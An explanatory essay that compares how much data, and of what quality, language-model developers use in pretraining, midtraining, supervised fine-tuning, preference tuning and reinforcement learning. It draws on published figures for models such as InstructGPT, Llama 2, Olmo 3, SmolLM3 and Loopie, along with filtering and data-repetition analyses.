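# Data quantity and quality across the stages of language-model training

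## The training stages and the claim about data

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text, and developers train it in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses trillions of words from web pages, books and code. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. These stages usually use far smaller collections that people or other models have written, selected or checked for the purpose. Many practitioners conclude that the later stages need less but better data. Whether they are right depends partly on what an example is at each stage, because web pages, written answers and maths problems serve different purposes in training.

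### From a web page to a maths problem

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and Karpathy's *State of GPT* (2023) estimates it at about three quarters of an English word. FineWeb is typical raw material. It is a collection of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues drew from 96 snapshots of the web and described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Their *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces a 69-token page from a British recipe site, about a peanut-flavoured custard on jam. Somebody wrote the page for other cooks, and nobody added questions or marked answers for the model. The Common Crawl foundation's software copied it in October 2021. The pipeline at Hugging Face, the company that curates FineWeb, then extracted the main text, checked the language and removed repetitive, low-quality and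 near-duplicate pages.

The correct answer at each position in the page is the token that comes next. After the words "thickened with egg", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to make the real continuation, "yolks", more probable. The same happens at every other position. Training lowers the loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It often continues a question with more questions, as Karpathy pointed out.

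Midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, keeps this objective and changes the data. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and switch to more selective data, such as strictly filtered web text, code, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, and question-and-answer pairs. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: smaller steps help training settle, and more noisy web text adds little after trillions of tokens of it. The Allen Institute for AI deliberately included instructions and chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer) in the midtraining data for its open model Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so the boundary between midtraining and the next stage is not sharp.

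Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) includes an example in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the response. The prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each, and the response begins "Hydrogen comes first as element number one." The objective is still next-token prediction, but the developers set the loss on the prompt to zero, so the model learns only from predicting the answer's tokens. Demonstrations can also come from another model, called a teacher model. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with SFT on synthetic examples containing long chains of thought, then with preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

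In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and training updates it according to their scores. An RL task consists of a prompt, an environment if the prompt needs one (such as a code repository), and a means of scoring answers. Suppose the prompt asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, and the answer key contains only the number 9. A person or program supplied the question and key, but the model writes the text it trains on. It makes, say, eight complete attempts, called rollouts. A verifier (the program, answer key or judge that scores an answer) gives 1 to each rollout that ends in 9 and 0 to the rest. If two succeed, the task's pass rate is 25%. A simple version of the method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each rollout's score, which leaves +0.75 for the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Training then raises the probability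 of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

### How the view took shape

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early form of the sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They made InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, in three steps. For SFT, contractors wrote demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked alternative model outputs on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. RL then used the reward model as its verifier on 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels.

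One comparison in the InstructGPT paper favors a small dataset, although the paper doesn't argue for small datasets in general. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3 model only on 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and others on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model to the demonstration-trained model just 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8% of the time, even though the FLAN and T0 datasets were each some 75 times larger. However, the smaller dataset's prompts resembled the test prompts, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while the public collections leaned towards classification and short questions with checkable answers. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations also belonged to the team that did the main judging.

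*Llama 2* argues for quality over quantity under the heading "Quality Is All You Need". Meta set aside millions of third-party examples, commissioned its own, and stopped at 27,540 because tens of thousands had proved enough. Results "notably improved", which the paper likens to the findings of LIMA, an experiment of the same year with a thousand examples. But Meta had changed the source, content and number of examples together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. For the next stage, Meta instead collected a much larger dataset of over 1.4 million human comparisons between answers, about fifty for each commissioned example, and the reward model's accuracy was still rising as more were added.

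The company was still using the same language a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "small but highly selective" dataset for the vision version of Llama 3, in which people or the company's best models rewrote and verified every sample.

These models are several generations old, and much RL has since moved from human preferences to problems with checkable answers. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a current version of the view in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*. They hold that each training phase has its own requirements for the quality, quantity and distribution of data, and they sort data into tiers. Text that has passed simple rules (L1) goes to large-scale pretraining. Text that a classifier has selected (L2) suits the end of pretraining and midtraining, and rewritten or synthetic text of textbook standard (L3) serves midtraining, SFT and RL.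 One of their reasons is that good data is expensive, so developers should use it where it improves the model most.

### Three claims that come apart

The common view bundles together three claims:

- Quantity falls: each later stage uses, or needs, less data than the stage before.
- Quality standards rise: data good enough for an early stage is not good enough for a later one.
- Quality can replace quantity: a smaller, better dataset can do the work of a larger, worse one.

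The claim that data quantity falls across the stages can mean that later stages use less data or that they need less. Developers use fewer demonstrations than web pages, but cost alone might explain this, since someone has to write or check each demonstration, while a crawler copies pages almost for free. The claim that later stages need less data is about learning, and the usual argument for it is that if a model has already gained an ability in pretraining, SFT only has to elicit it, which should take less data than teaching it from nothing.

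Data quality standards can rise without the quantity of data falling. In the datasets that Wang, Fu and colleagues released, the mathematics collection shrinks from 170 billion tokens in L1 to 33 billion in L2 after filtering. It then grows to 88 billion in L3, because a model can keep writing new problems and textbook passages as long as there is money for computing. The Chinese web text also grows from L2 to L3, from 120 to 200 billion tokens. Only the English web text shrinks between those levels, from 1.8 trillion to 200 billion.

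Their main test of staging has a similar limit. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice from scratch, each time on 120 billion tokens drawn equally from the three tiers. One run mixed the tiers throughout, and the other used them in order from lowest quality to highest, 40 billion tokens at a time. The ordered run averaged 31.66 across the benchmarks, against 30.17 for the mixed run. The gain is modest, and both models scored close to chance on several of the multiple-choice tests. The result favours saving better data for later, but all three phases were the same size and none involved SFT or RL, so the experiment doesn't test whether less data is enough for later stages.

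Not everyone who writes about the stages sees a steady decline in data quantity. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, describe current best practice as large and diverse data for pretraining, a small set of hard examples for SFT, and large-scale data again for RL, where more feedback often matters more than accurate labels. If that is right, quantity falls and then recovers, and at least one standard of quality loosens at the end. Their support for the pattern is mostly mathematical. They analyse a simplified transformer on a linear regression task and check the results on GPT-2, a small model by current standards. Their stand-in for RL penalises errors in the final answer without sampling rollouts. The analysis explains how such a pattern could arise, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern holds for a modern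 reasoning model.

Testing whether quality can replace quantity requires varying the number of examples and their quality separately. Neither the InstructGPT comparison nor Meta's change of datasets did this. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) described the effects of managing SFT data as "still under debate".

### What counts as quantity

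The simplest measure is the number of unique examples, which counts each distinct document, demonstration or task once, however often training uses it. The number of tokens trained on is a different measure, because developers repeat data. One pass through a dataset is an epoch. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for 16 epochs on about 13,000 SFT prompts, or about 208,000 presentations, while the Llama 2 team ran two epochs over 27,540 demonstrations, or about 55,000. InstructGPT had about half as many unique examples but nearly four times as many presentations. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the data deliberately because people kept preferring the answers of models trained for more epochs, even though the model began to overfit after one epoch, meaning that its predictions on held-out demonstrations got worse.

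RL adds a third measure, the number of tokens generated. The remainder problem above is one unique example of perhaps twenty tokens. If each of the eight rollouts runs to 5,000 tokens, the model writes 40,000 tokens to learn from it once, compared with the 69 tokens in the recipe page.

The stages can also be compared by compute, the amount of arithmetic that training performs. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day) and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. RL used 2.4 times as many prompts as SFT and about 12 times the compute, although some of the RL compute went to pretraining text that the researchers mixed in. In this early case, then, quantity rose from SFT to RL by either measure, and both stages were tiny compared with pretraining.

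The gap in compute has narrowed in at least one recent case. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 processors. This extension took roughly 4,700 processor-days, about 12% of the roughly 40,700 used in the main pretraining phase, not counting their earlier RL. The corresponding share for InstructGPT was under 2%. A dataset with very few tasks can still use much of the compute, so it helps to track compute per example, which is all the arithmetic done on one unique example, including rollouts and repeated use.

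### What counts as quality

In pretraining, quality mostly means clean and informative text. Cleaning removes menus, duplicates and garbled pages. Informativeness is harder to define, so developers have to choose a measure. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model give pages up to five points for educational value, and found that a cut-off of three gave the best average results. The scale is based on school teaching, so material at primary or grade-school level gets the top marks and advanced content loses points. The filtered set has a smaller share of recipes than the original. A model trained on it predicts academic papers better, and Reddit posts worse, than one trained on plain FineWeb. "High quality" here means good for certain purposes, and a different scale would have kept different pages.

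For SFT, "quality" covers several properties. A demonstration should be correct, and a set of them should be consistent in style and format. Wang, Zhong and colleagues add diversity and complexity, and Javanmard and colleagues define good SFT data by how difficult it is for the pretrained model. In work on reasoning, length can also count, since a long chain of thought shows more of the steps. Data can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The periodic-table poem, which Meta's developers chose to illustrate their high-quality data, is accurate and follows the instructions, but its line for oxygen ("More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make") barely makes sense.

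In RL nobody needs to write a good answer, so the quality of an example depends on its scoring and difficulty. If the answer key for the remainder problem had 8 instead of 9, training would push the model away from correct reasoning every time it solved the problem, however well the question was worded. The right difficulty depends on the model. When all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, each score equals the average, so the model has no differences to learn from. The same problem can therefore be too hard to teach a weak model anything, useful to a better one, and useless again once that model has mastered it.

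## How many examples and tokens published models used

Three recent reports give figures for most training stages, which makes it possible to check whether later stages use less data. Ettinger and colleagues document Olmo 3, and the table gives the numbers for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) covers a model with 3 billion parameters. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, describe Loopie, a pair of models that run each of their layers twice. Only the last column of the table includes repeats. Long-context training uses longer documents to prepare the model for longer inputs.

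| Model | Stage | Unique examples | Unique tokens | Epochs | Tokens trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining | at most 3.4 billion documents | under 5.5 trillion | varies by source | 5.5 trillion |
| Olmo 3 | Midtraining | at most 236 million documents | at most 100 billion | two parallel runs | 200 billion |
| Olmo 3 | Long context | long documents plus midtraining data | at most 100 billion | one run | 100 billion |
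| Olmo 3 | SFT | 2.25 million demonstrations | 9–25 billion (estimate) | 2 | 18–50 billion (estimate) |
| Olmo 3 | Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | 1.6–4.4 billion (estimate) | 1 | 1.6–4.4 billion (estimate) |
| Olmo 3 | RL | 104,869 tasks | about 20 million, in prompts (estimate) | several in the extended run | over 8 billion generated per epoch (estimate) |
| SmolLM3 | Pretraining | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | 11.2 trillion |
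| SmolLM3 | Long context | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | 100 billion |
| SmolLM3 | Reasoning midtraining | not disclosed | 35 billion | 4 | 140 billion |
| SmolLM3 | SFT | not disclosed | 1.8 billion | 4 | about 8 billion |
| SmolLM3 | Preference tuning | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Loopie | Pretraining | not disclosed | 570 billion | 4 | 2.28 trillion |
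| Loopie | Midtraining ("annealing") | not disclosed | 1.26 trillion | 1 | 1.26 trillion |
| Loopie | SFT ("supervised pre-training") | not disclosed | about 200 billion | about 10 | 2 trillion |
| Loopie | RL | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

SmolLM3 had no RL stage. Gao and colleagues also mention 3 trillion tokens for Loopie's first stage, but four epochs over 570 billion tokens come to 2.28 trillion.

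### Olmo 3 from web pages to RL tasks

Olmo 3 is the only one of the three with a count of examples at nearly every stage. Its web data started as 252.6 billion documents. Rules on spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final pretraining mix contained about a third of those, plus academic PDFs, code and mathematics, for a total of 5.93 trillion tokens. Training of the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens.

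Ettinger and colleagues count 3.87 billion documents in the mix, or roughly 1,500 tokens per document. The number of unique documents must be lower, because some sources have more documents in the mix than in the pool they came from. The code pool, for example, has 167 million documents, but the mix has 526 million code documents because the team repeated the code about three times. Capping such sources at the size of their pools gives at most 3.4 billion unique documents. The team also repeated the best web pages up to seven times, so the number may be lower still.

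Midtraining used a mix of 100 billion tokens, 55 times fewer than pretraining. (The team trained on the mix twice in parallel and merged the two models, so it processed 200 billion tokens in total.) The number of documents fell much less, by a factor of about 15, to 236 million. Many of these documents are tiny, including about 101 million multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit threads, at under 60 tokens each. The document count is again an upper limit, apparently because a text that spans several training sequences can be counted more than once. The long-context stage then used another 100 billion tokens, the same size as the midtraining mix.

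For SFT the team used 2.25 million demonstrations, about a hundredth of the number of midtraining documents. Several collections of reasoning traces in the midtraining pool give a rough guide to the demonstrations' length, averaging about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens per trace. The longest come from QwQ-32B, a teacher model that also wrote many of the SFT responses. At those lengths, the SFT set would hold 9 to 25 billion tokens. The midtraining mix has only 4 to 11 times as many, so most of the hundredfold drop in the number of examples comes from SFT examples being longer.

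Even the figure of 2.25 million overstates how many different problems the model saw. The team kept up to 16 responses per prompt for some sources, which supply 62% of the demonstrations. The largest of these sources has 753,000 maths demonstrations, which would cover about 47,000 problems at 16 responses each. If every prompt in these sources had 16 responses, the whole SFT set would contain about 930,000 distinct prompts.

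Preference tuning used 200,000 prompts, each with a better answer from a strong model and a worse one from a weak model. If the answers were as long as the SFT traces, the total would be 1.6 to 4.4 billion tokens.

RL used 104,869 tasks. Assuming 200 tokens per prompt, the developers supplied about 20 million tokens of text, not counting answer keys and tests. The model generated far more, because its rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens. Eight rollouts per task, the number the team used when measuring difficulty for the 7B model, would produce more than 8 billion tokens in one epoch. By these estimates, RL used about half as many examples as preference tuning but two to five times as many tokens.

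The size of the overall decline depends heavily on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. From pretraining to RL, the number of unique examples fell by a factor of up to 33,000, while the number of tokens fell by a factor of about 650 for a single epoch of RL. The team later extended RL from the first release's 750 steps to 2,300 on the same tasks. This roughly tripled the amount of generated text without adding new examples, so the token gap narrowed further. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, and performance had not fully levelled off.

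### Larger sets late in training

Loopie doesn't follow the pattern in either unique tokens or tokens trained on. Its unique tokens rise from 570 billion in the first stage to 1.26 trillion in the second, then drop to about 200 billion in the third. The tokens it trained on fall from 2.28 trillion to 1.26 trillion, then rise to 2 trillion. Gao and colleagues kept the first stage small because they had found in earlier work that repeating good text can work better than training once on a larger, worse collection. Their second stage is large partly because models generated much of its text. It includes 351 billion tokens of SFT-style questions and answers, plus synthetic textbooks, rewritten web pages and dialogues about code.

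The third stage uses the data and objective of SFT at the scale of pretraining. Each update covers at least 128 million tokens, roughly a thousand times the usual amount. Gao and colleagues estimate that conventional SFT uses 10 to 100 billion tokens in total, based on recipes such as Olmo 3's. In their run, scores on hard mathematics and coding were still rising at 2 trillion tokens, and scores on general knowledge also rose. This is good evidence that a model can benefit from far more SFT data than developers normally use, but weaker evidence that it needs that much, because the batch size and sequence length also differed from ordinary SFT.

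The larger Loopie model scores 81.28 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 80.52 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Gao and colleagues stress that Loopie had only 3.5 trillion pretraining tokens, compared with Nemotron's 25 trillion. But the 3.5 trillion figure excludes Loopie's 2 trillion tokens of supervised pretraining, which bring its total to 5.5 trillion.

For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues assembled a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and drew 100 billion from it. A general shortage of data therefore cannot explain why this stage was so much smaller than pretraining, although some individual sources did run out. The team used all 10.7 billion tokens of one maths collection but only 5 billion of the 487 billion in a set of synthetic questions and answers. Their policy was to hold back valuable but small sources for midtraining, because these would have little effect among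 trillions of other tokens. Part of the decline in quantity thus results from how developers sort their data, and is weak evidence of how much data a later stage could use.

Stage totals are also hard to compare because developers use similar data in different stages. OpenThoughts3 is a public collection of reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues used its maths problems for SFT, where they make up a third of the demonstrations. Hugging Face used the collection for midtraining, together with part of an NVIDIA dataset, which is why SmolLM3's midtraining set is so large (35 billion tokens) and its SFT set so small (1.8 billion). Counting the midtraining tokens as SFT would make the SFT set about 20 times larger. Olmo 3's midtraining mix likewise contains up to 20 million documents that are instructions or reasoning traces, around nine times the number of demonstrations in its SFT set.

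Developers make a similar choice between SFT and RL. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA generated questions from the financial filings of large American companies and had teacher models solve them with search tools. NVIDIA then assigned each question to the SFT or RL pool by difficulty, so the size of each pool depended partly on the cutoff it chose.

### Few tasks and long answers

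NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an RL batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per sample, and a limit of 48,000 tokens per rollout, later raised to 64,000. It is unclear whether the 8,192 refers to tasks or rollouts. If it refers to rollouts, which is the smaller reading, each update covers 512 tasks. At an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, a cautious figure based on Olmo 3, one update would generate 82 million tokens. Olmo 3's 32B model processed about 8 million tokens per update in pretraining.

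The total number of rollouts need not be very large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives 1.2 million across 21 environment configurations for Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier NVIDIA model. That is about half the number of demonstrations in Olmo 3's SFT set. At 16 rollouts per task, they would require 75,000 tasks, or fewer if tasks were repeated. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, they would contain 12 billion tokens.

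Tasks also vary widely in how much text they produce, so in a tally of tasks a short maths question counts the same as a long repair to a code repository. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses a separate RL stage for software engineering because rollouts on those tasks take much longer to generate and usually need longer contexts.

### Changes since 2023

SFT sets have grown greatly, judging by models from different developers. Olmo 3's 2.25 million demonstrations in 2025 are about 80 times Llama 2's 27,540 and over 170 times InstructGPT's 13,000. The main change is that other models, rather than annotators, wrote most of Olmo 3's answers, and a model can answer the same question 16 times at little extra cost. The older demonstrations also had no long chains of thought, so the number of tokens has probably grown even more.

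The other post-training sets grew less or shrank. RL tasks increased only about threefold, from InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts to Olmo 3's 105,000. Preference data fell from Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons to Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, though Meta used its comparisons to train a reward model.

Comparing successive versions of one model family would be fairer, but the evidence is less complete. The Allen Institute's models allow an indirect comparison. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) made the assistant version of OLMo 2 by adapting the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training project. The Tülu 3 SFT collection, including examples later filtered out, has 1.95 million examples and 1.61 billion tokens, about 830 tokens per example. If OLMo 2's SFT set was no larger than this, the set for Olmo 3's reasoning model has slightly more examples and roughly 6 to 15 times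 as many tokens. The SFT data therefore seems likely to have grown, mostly through longer answers.

In the same family, the 32B models used less data in the earlier stages. OLMo 2 32B used 6.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 600 billion for midtraining, counting all the runs that the team merged. Olmo 3 32B used 5.5 trillion and 200 billion. The gap between early and late stages narrowed because the early stages shrank and the late ones grew, at least at this model size. The 7B models fit this pattern less well, since their pretraining grew from 4 trillion tokens to 5.9 trillion.

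NVIDIA's reports also suggest that post-training grew, mostly in compute and in the length allowed for each rollout. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a significant increase in post-training compute over the previous Nano model and the developers' first effort to scale up RL. Between Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super, the final limit on each rollout doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, while the batch size and the number of rollouts per sample stayed the same. A higher limit doesn't guarantee longer rollouts, and neither the higher limit nor the added compute establishes that the number of unique tasks grew.

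### Small shares and small numbers

People often express the size of post-training data as a share of pretraining data, but a share below one percent can still mean millions of examples or billions of tokens. SmolLM3's SFT set is about 0.016% of its 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens, yet it has 1.8 billion tokens, or around 1.35 billion words, enough to fill some 13,500 books of 100,000 words each. Olmo 3's SFT set is between 0.2% and 0.5% of its pretraining tokens on the estimates above, and it contains millions of worked answers.

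An SFT set's share also depends on the size of the pretraining corpus it is compared with. Measured against Loopie's 570 billion unique pretraining tokens, SmolLM3's SFT set would have a share of 0.3%, which is 20 times its actual share. If a developer doubled its SFT set and tripled its pretraining corpus, the share would fall by a third. The absolute number is therefore more useful for judging whether later stages need less data, preferably with a separate count for each skill. Olmo 3's SFT mixture, for example, includes 753,000 maths demonstrations from a single source, about 5,000 on working with tables, and 290 on the model's own identity.

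## Pretraining: how strictly to filter and why the best data comes last

Developers discard most of the text they collect for pretraining, as they did with Olmo 3's web data. They choose how strictly to filter and in what order to train on what remains. Both choices depend on other features of the training run, particularly its length and learning rate.

### From a crawl to a threshold

A pipeline like FineWeb's first extracts the main text from each page's HTML, then uses a small classifier to check the language, and then removes duplicates. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical signatures from them, in 14 groups of eight. The probability that any one signature matches between two pages is s, the share of their combined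 five-word runs that both contain. The pipeline treats two pages as duplicates if all eight signatures match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. It therefore catches 77% of pairs that overlap by three quarters, but only 5% of pairs that overlap by half.

Even deduplication can go too far. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all their web snapshots at once, which barely improved their models. In one old snapshot, the 10% of the text they kept was worse training data than the 90% they removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better.

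Rule-based filters use simple statistics about a page. For example, FineWeb's pipeline drops pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, since these tend to be lists and navigation text. Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, apply these rules before deduplication.

The quality classifier makes a finer judgment. Grading billions of pages with a large language model would cost too much, so for FineWeb-Edu a large model graded a sample and a small classifier learned to predict its grades. DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing pretraining datasets, trained a fast word-based classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text. The good examples came from synthetic instructions and answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A high DCLM score therefore means that a page resembles a clear answer to a question. (Some developers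 also filter out harmful material, which is a separate aim.)

Finally, the developers choose a threshold, and a high one can remove most of the data. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026) put three classifiers' scores on a common scale and added them, giving each FineWeb document between 0 and 15 points. About 53% of documents scored below 4, and these were mostly addresses and advertisements. Roughly 10% scored 6 or more, and barely 1% scored 8 or more. If documents in every band have the same average length, a threshold of 6 leaves 1.5 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 8 leaves under 200 billion.

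### The cost of a smaller pool

A model with a fixed training budget gets through a small pool sooner and has to start again. The standard estimate of what this costs comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the journal version of work from 2023. They trained 400 models with different amounts of repetition and fitted this formula:

effective data = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

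U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. The result is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

For a pool of 100 billion tokens, four epochs mean three repeats, so the effective data is 100 + 1,500 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 372 billion tokens. That is only 7% less than the 400 billion tokens the model trained on. Twenty epochs give about 1.18 trillion effective tokens instead of 2 trillion. The fourth pass adds as much as 85 billion fresh tokens would, but the twentieth adds only as much as 29 billion. However long training continues, the effective data can't exceed 1.6 trillion tokens. These figures round the fitted constant from about 15.4 to 15, which changes the twenty-epoch result by only about 1%.

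In the formula, effective data always rises with more passes, but in practice a model can overfit to text it has seen too often, and larger models do so sooner. The formula also does not cover repetition in SFT.

The formula also helps explain why the best threshold depends on the training budget. Suppose a developer can use either a strict pool of 100 billion tokens or a looser one of 400 billion, and a token from the strict pool is worth 1.5 tokens from the looser one when both are fresh. (The 1.5 is invented for illustration.) The table gives the value of each pool in fresh tokens from the looser pool.

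| Tokens trained on | Value of strict pool | Value of looser pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 150 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.17 trillion | 0.97 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 1.77 trillion | 1.80 trillion |
| 4 trillion | 2.23 trillion | 3.11 trillion |

The strict pool is better for training runs of up to about 1.9 trillion tokens. A run of that length repeats the strict pool 19 times, but would repeat the looser pool just under five times. For longer runs the developer should relax the filtering threshold, and for much longer ones relax it again.

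Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, made this argument for models that connect images with text. LAION, a public collection of captioned images, kept only about 10% of what its makers crawled, and developers usually chose such cut-offs without considering how long they would train. Goyal and colleagues found that this was often a mistake, because good data quickly became less useful when repeated. Their evidence comes from a different kind of model, and treating good text as worth a fixed amount of ordinary text is a simplification. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 language models on 23 curated datasets to measure how deduplication, rules and rewriting affect how performance improves with scale.

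### Filtered and raw text in longer runs

More recent experiments suggest that strict filtering has a second drawback, even when no data is repeated. Fan, Xian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 billion tokens on raw FineWeb and on several filtered versions, including FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model averaged 46.8 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for the raw-data model. But the models trained on text with high quality scores started well and then gained less and less from further training. The FineWeb-Edu model hadn't completed even one pass through its 1.3-trillion-token dataset.

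The researchers attribute this to high-scoring pages being similar in meaning, so a model may train repeatedly on much the same content in different documents. They tested this on 500 groups of FineWeb pages, about 500 billion tokens, where such overlap was unusually common. They trained one model on the raw text and another on the top-scoring 20%. Over 400 billion tokens of training, the raw-text model caught up with the other and finished ahead.

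The top 20% would have come to roughly 100 billion tokens, so the second model trained on it about four times. According to the repetition formula, the penalty for this should have been only 7%, which seems too small to explain the result. A third model's result supports the similarity explanation. That model trained on a subset of the same size, chosen for both quality and variety, and did best of the three.

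They chose this subset with a method called DATAMASK. It gives each page a probability of selection, then repeatedly draws trial subsets, scores them, and raises the probabilities of pages in the better ones. A subset scores well if its pages have high quality scores and differ from one another. They discarded the worst 40–50% of pages in the full FineWeb dataset, then used DATAMASK to select 1.5 trillion tokens from the rest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on this set averaged 48.1, ahead of models trained on raw FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. This is evidence for filtering when the filter also preserves variety.

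The filtered sets had smaller advantages when Fan, Xian and colleagues trained a larger model on 300 billion tokens. The model was a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. On average, FineWeb-Edu led raw FineWeb by about half a point, and another filtered set, UltraFineWeb, trailed by more than a point. Results varied widely by task. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 40.7 to 50.0, but lowered it on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, from 53.8 to 50.4.

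Strict educational filtering may also worsen a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures on models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters. They report that FineWeb-Edu preserved or improved accuracy on science questions but worsened calibration. Their measure is rough because it compares average confidence and accuracy across whole benchmarks, not on individual answers.

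Loopie's first stage combined strict filtering with repetition, though it is more an example of that approach than a test of it. By the formula, its four epochs over 570 billion tokens count as about 2.12 trillion fresh tokens, only 7% less than it trained on, so strict filtering loses little at that length. If Gao and colleagues had continued to 15 trillion tokens with the same pool, those would have counted as only about 7.5 trillion fresh tokens, and a larger, less strictly filtered pool would probably have been better.

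Developers can also filter more loosely for most of pretraining and more strictly near the end. This leaves enough varied text for the long first phase and saves the small pool of excellent text for midtraining, where one pass over it may be enough.

### Why late data leaves a stronger mark

Scarce data has little effect when it is spread thinly, so Olmo 3's developers saved small, valuable sources for midtraining. Ten billion tokens would make up 0.2% of each pretraining batch but 10% of each midtraining batch. The reason for putting the concentrated phase last also depends on how training updates the model's weights.

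At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the loss on the current batch, and moves them that way. The learning rate, which scales these moves, usually rises to a peak during a short warm-up and falls later. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the rest of training, following half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it at the peak for most of training and lowers it only near the end.

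The learning rate falls because every batch is a small sample of the data. Part of each gradient points towards a generally better model, and the rest is noise from the particular documents in the batch. Large steps make faster progress but also pick up more noise, which smaller steps at the end let average out.

The usual optimiser, AdamW, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so earlier updates gradually fade. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, express the share of the final weights that comes from update i as

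cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), multiplying over every later step j,

where η is the learning rate at that step and λ is the strength of the shrinkage. The first factor is how large the update was, and the product is how much of it survived.

The larger Loopie model trained with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, so each step multiplied the contribution of all earlier steps by 0.99997. At about 8.4 million tokens per step, a contribution fell to 37% of its original size after about 33,000 steps, or 280 billion tokens. By the end of the 1.26-trillion-token second stage, an update from the start of that stage contributed about 1% as much as the last one.

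This doesn't mean the model had forgotten 99% of what it read there, because later documents teach the same grammar and many of the same facts again. Later documents repeat rare material less, so its position in training matters more. Early updates also lose value because they were computed for a model whose other weights have since changed, an effect Bergsma and colleagues call drift.

Noise is another reason to save clean text for late in training. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified regression model in which low-quality data has noisier labels. Noise from early batches fades as training continues, but noise from the last batches remains when training stops. In this model, with a constant learning rate and batch size, it is best to use the noisy data first and all the clean data at the end.

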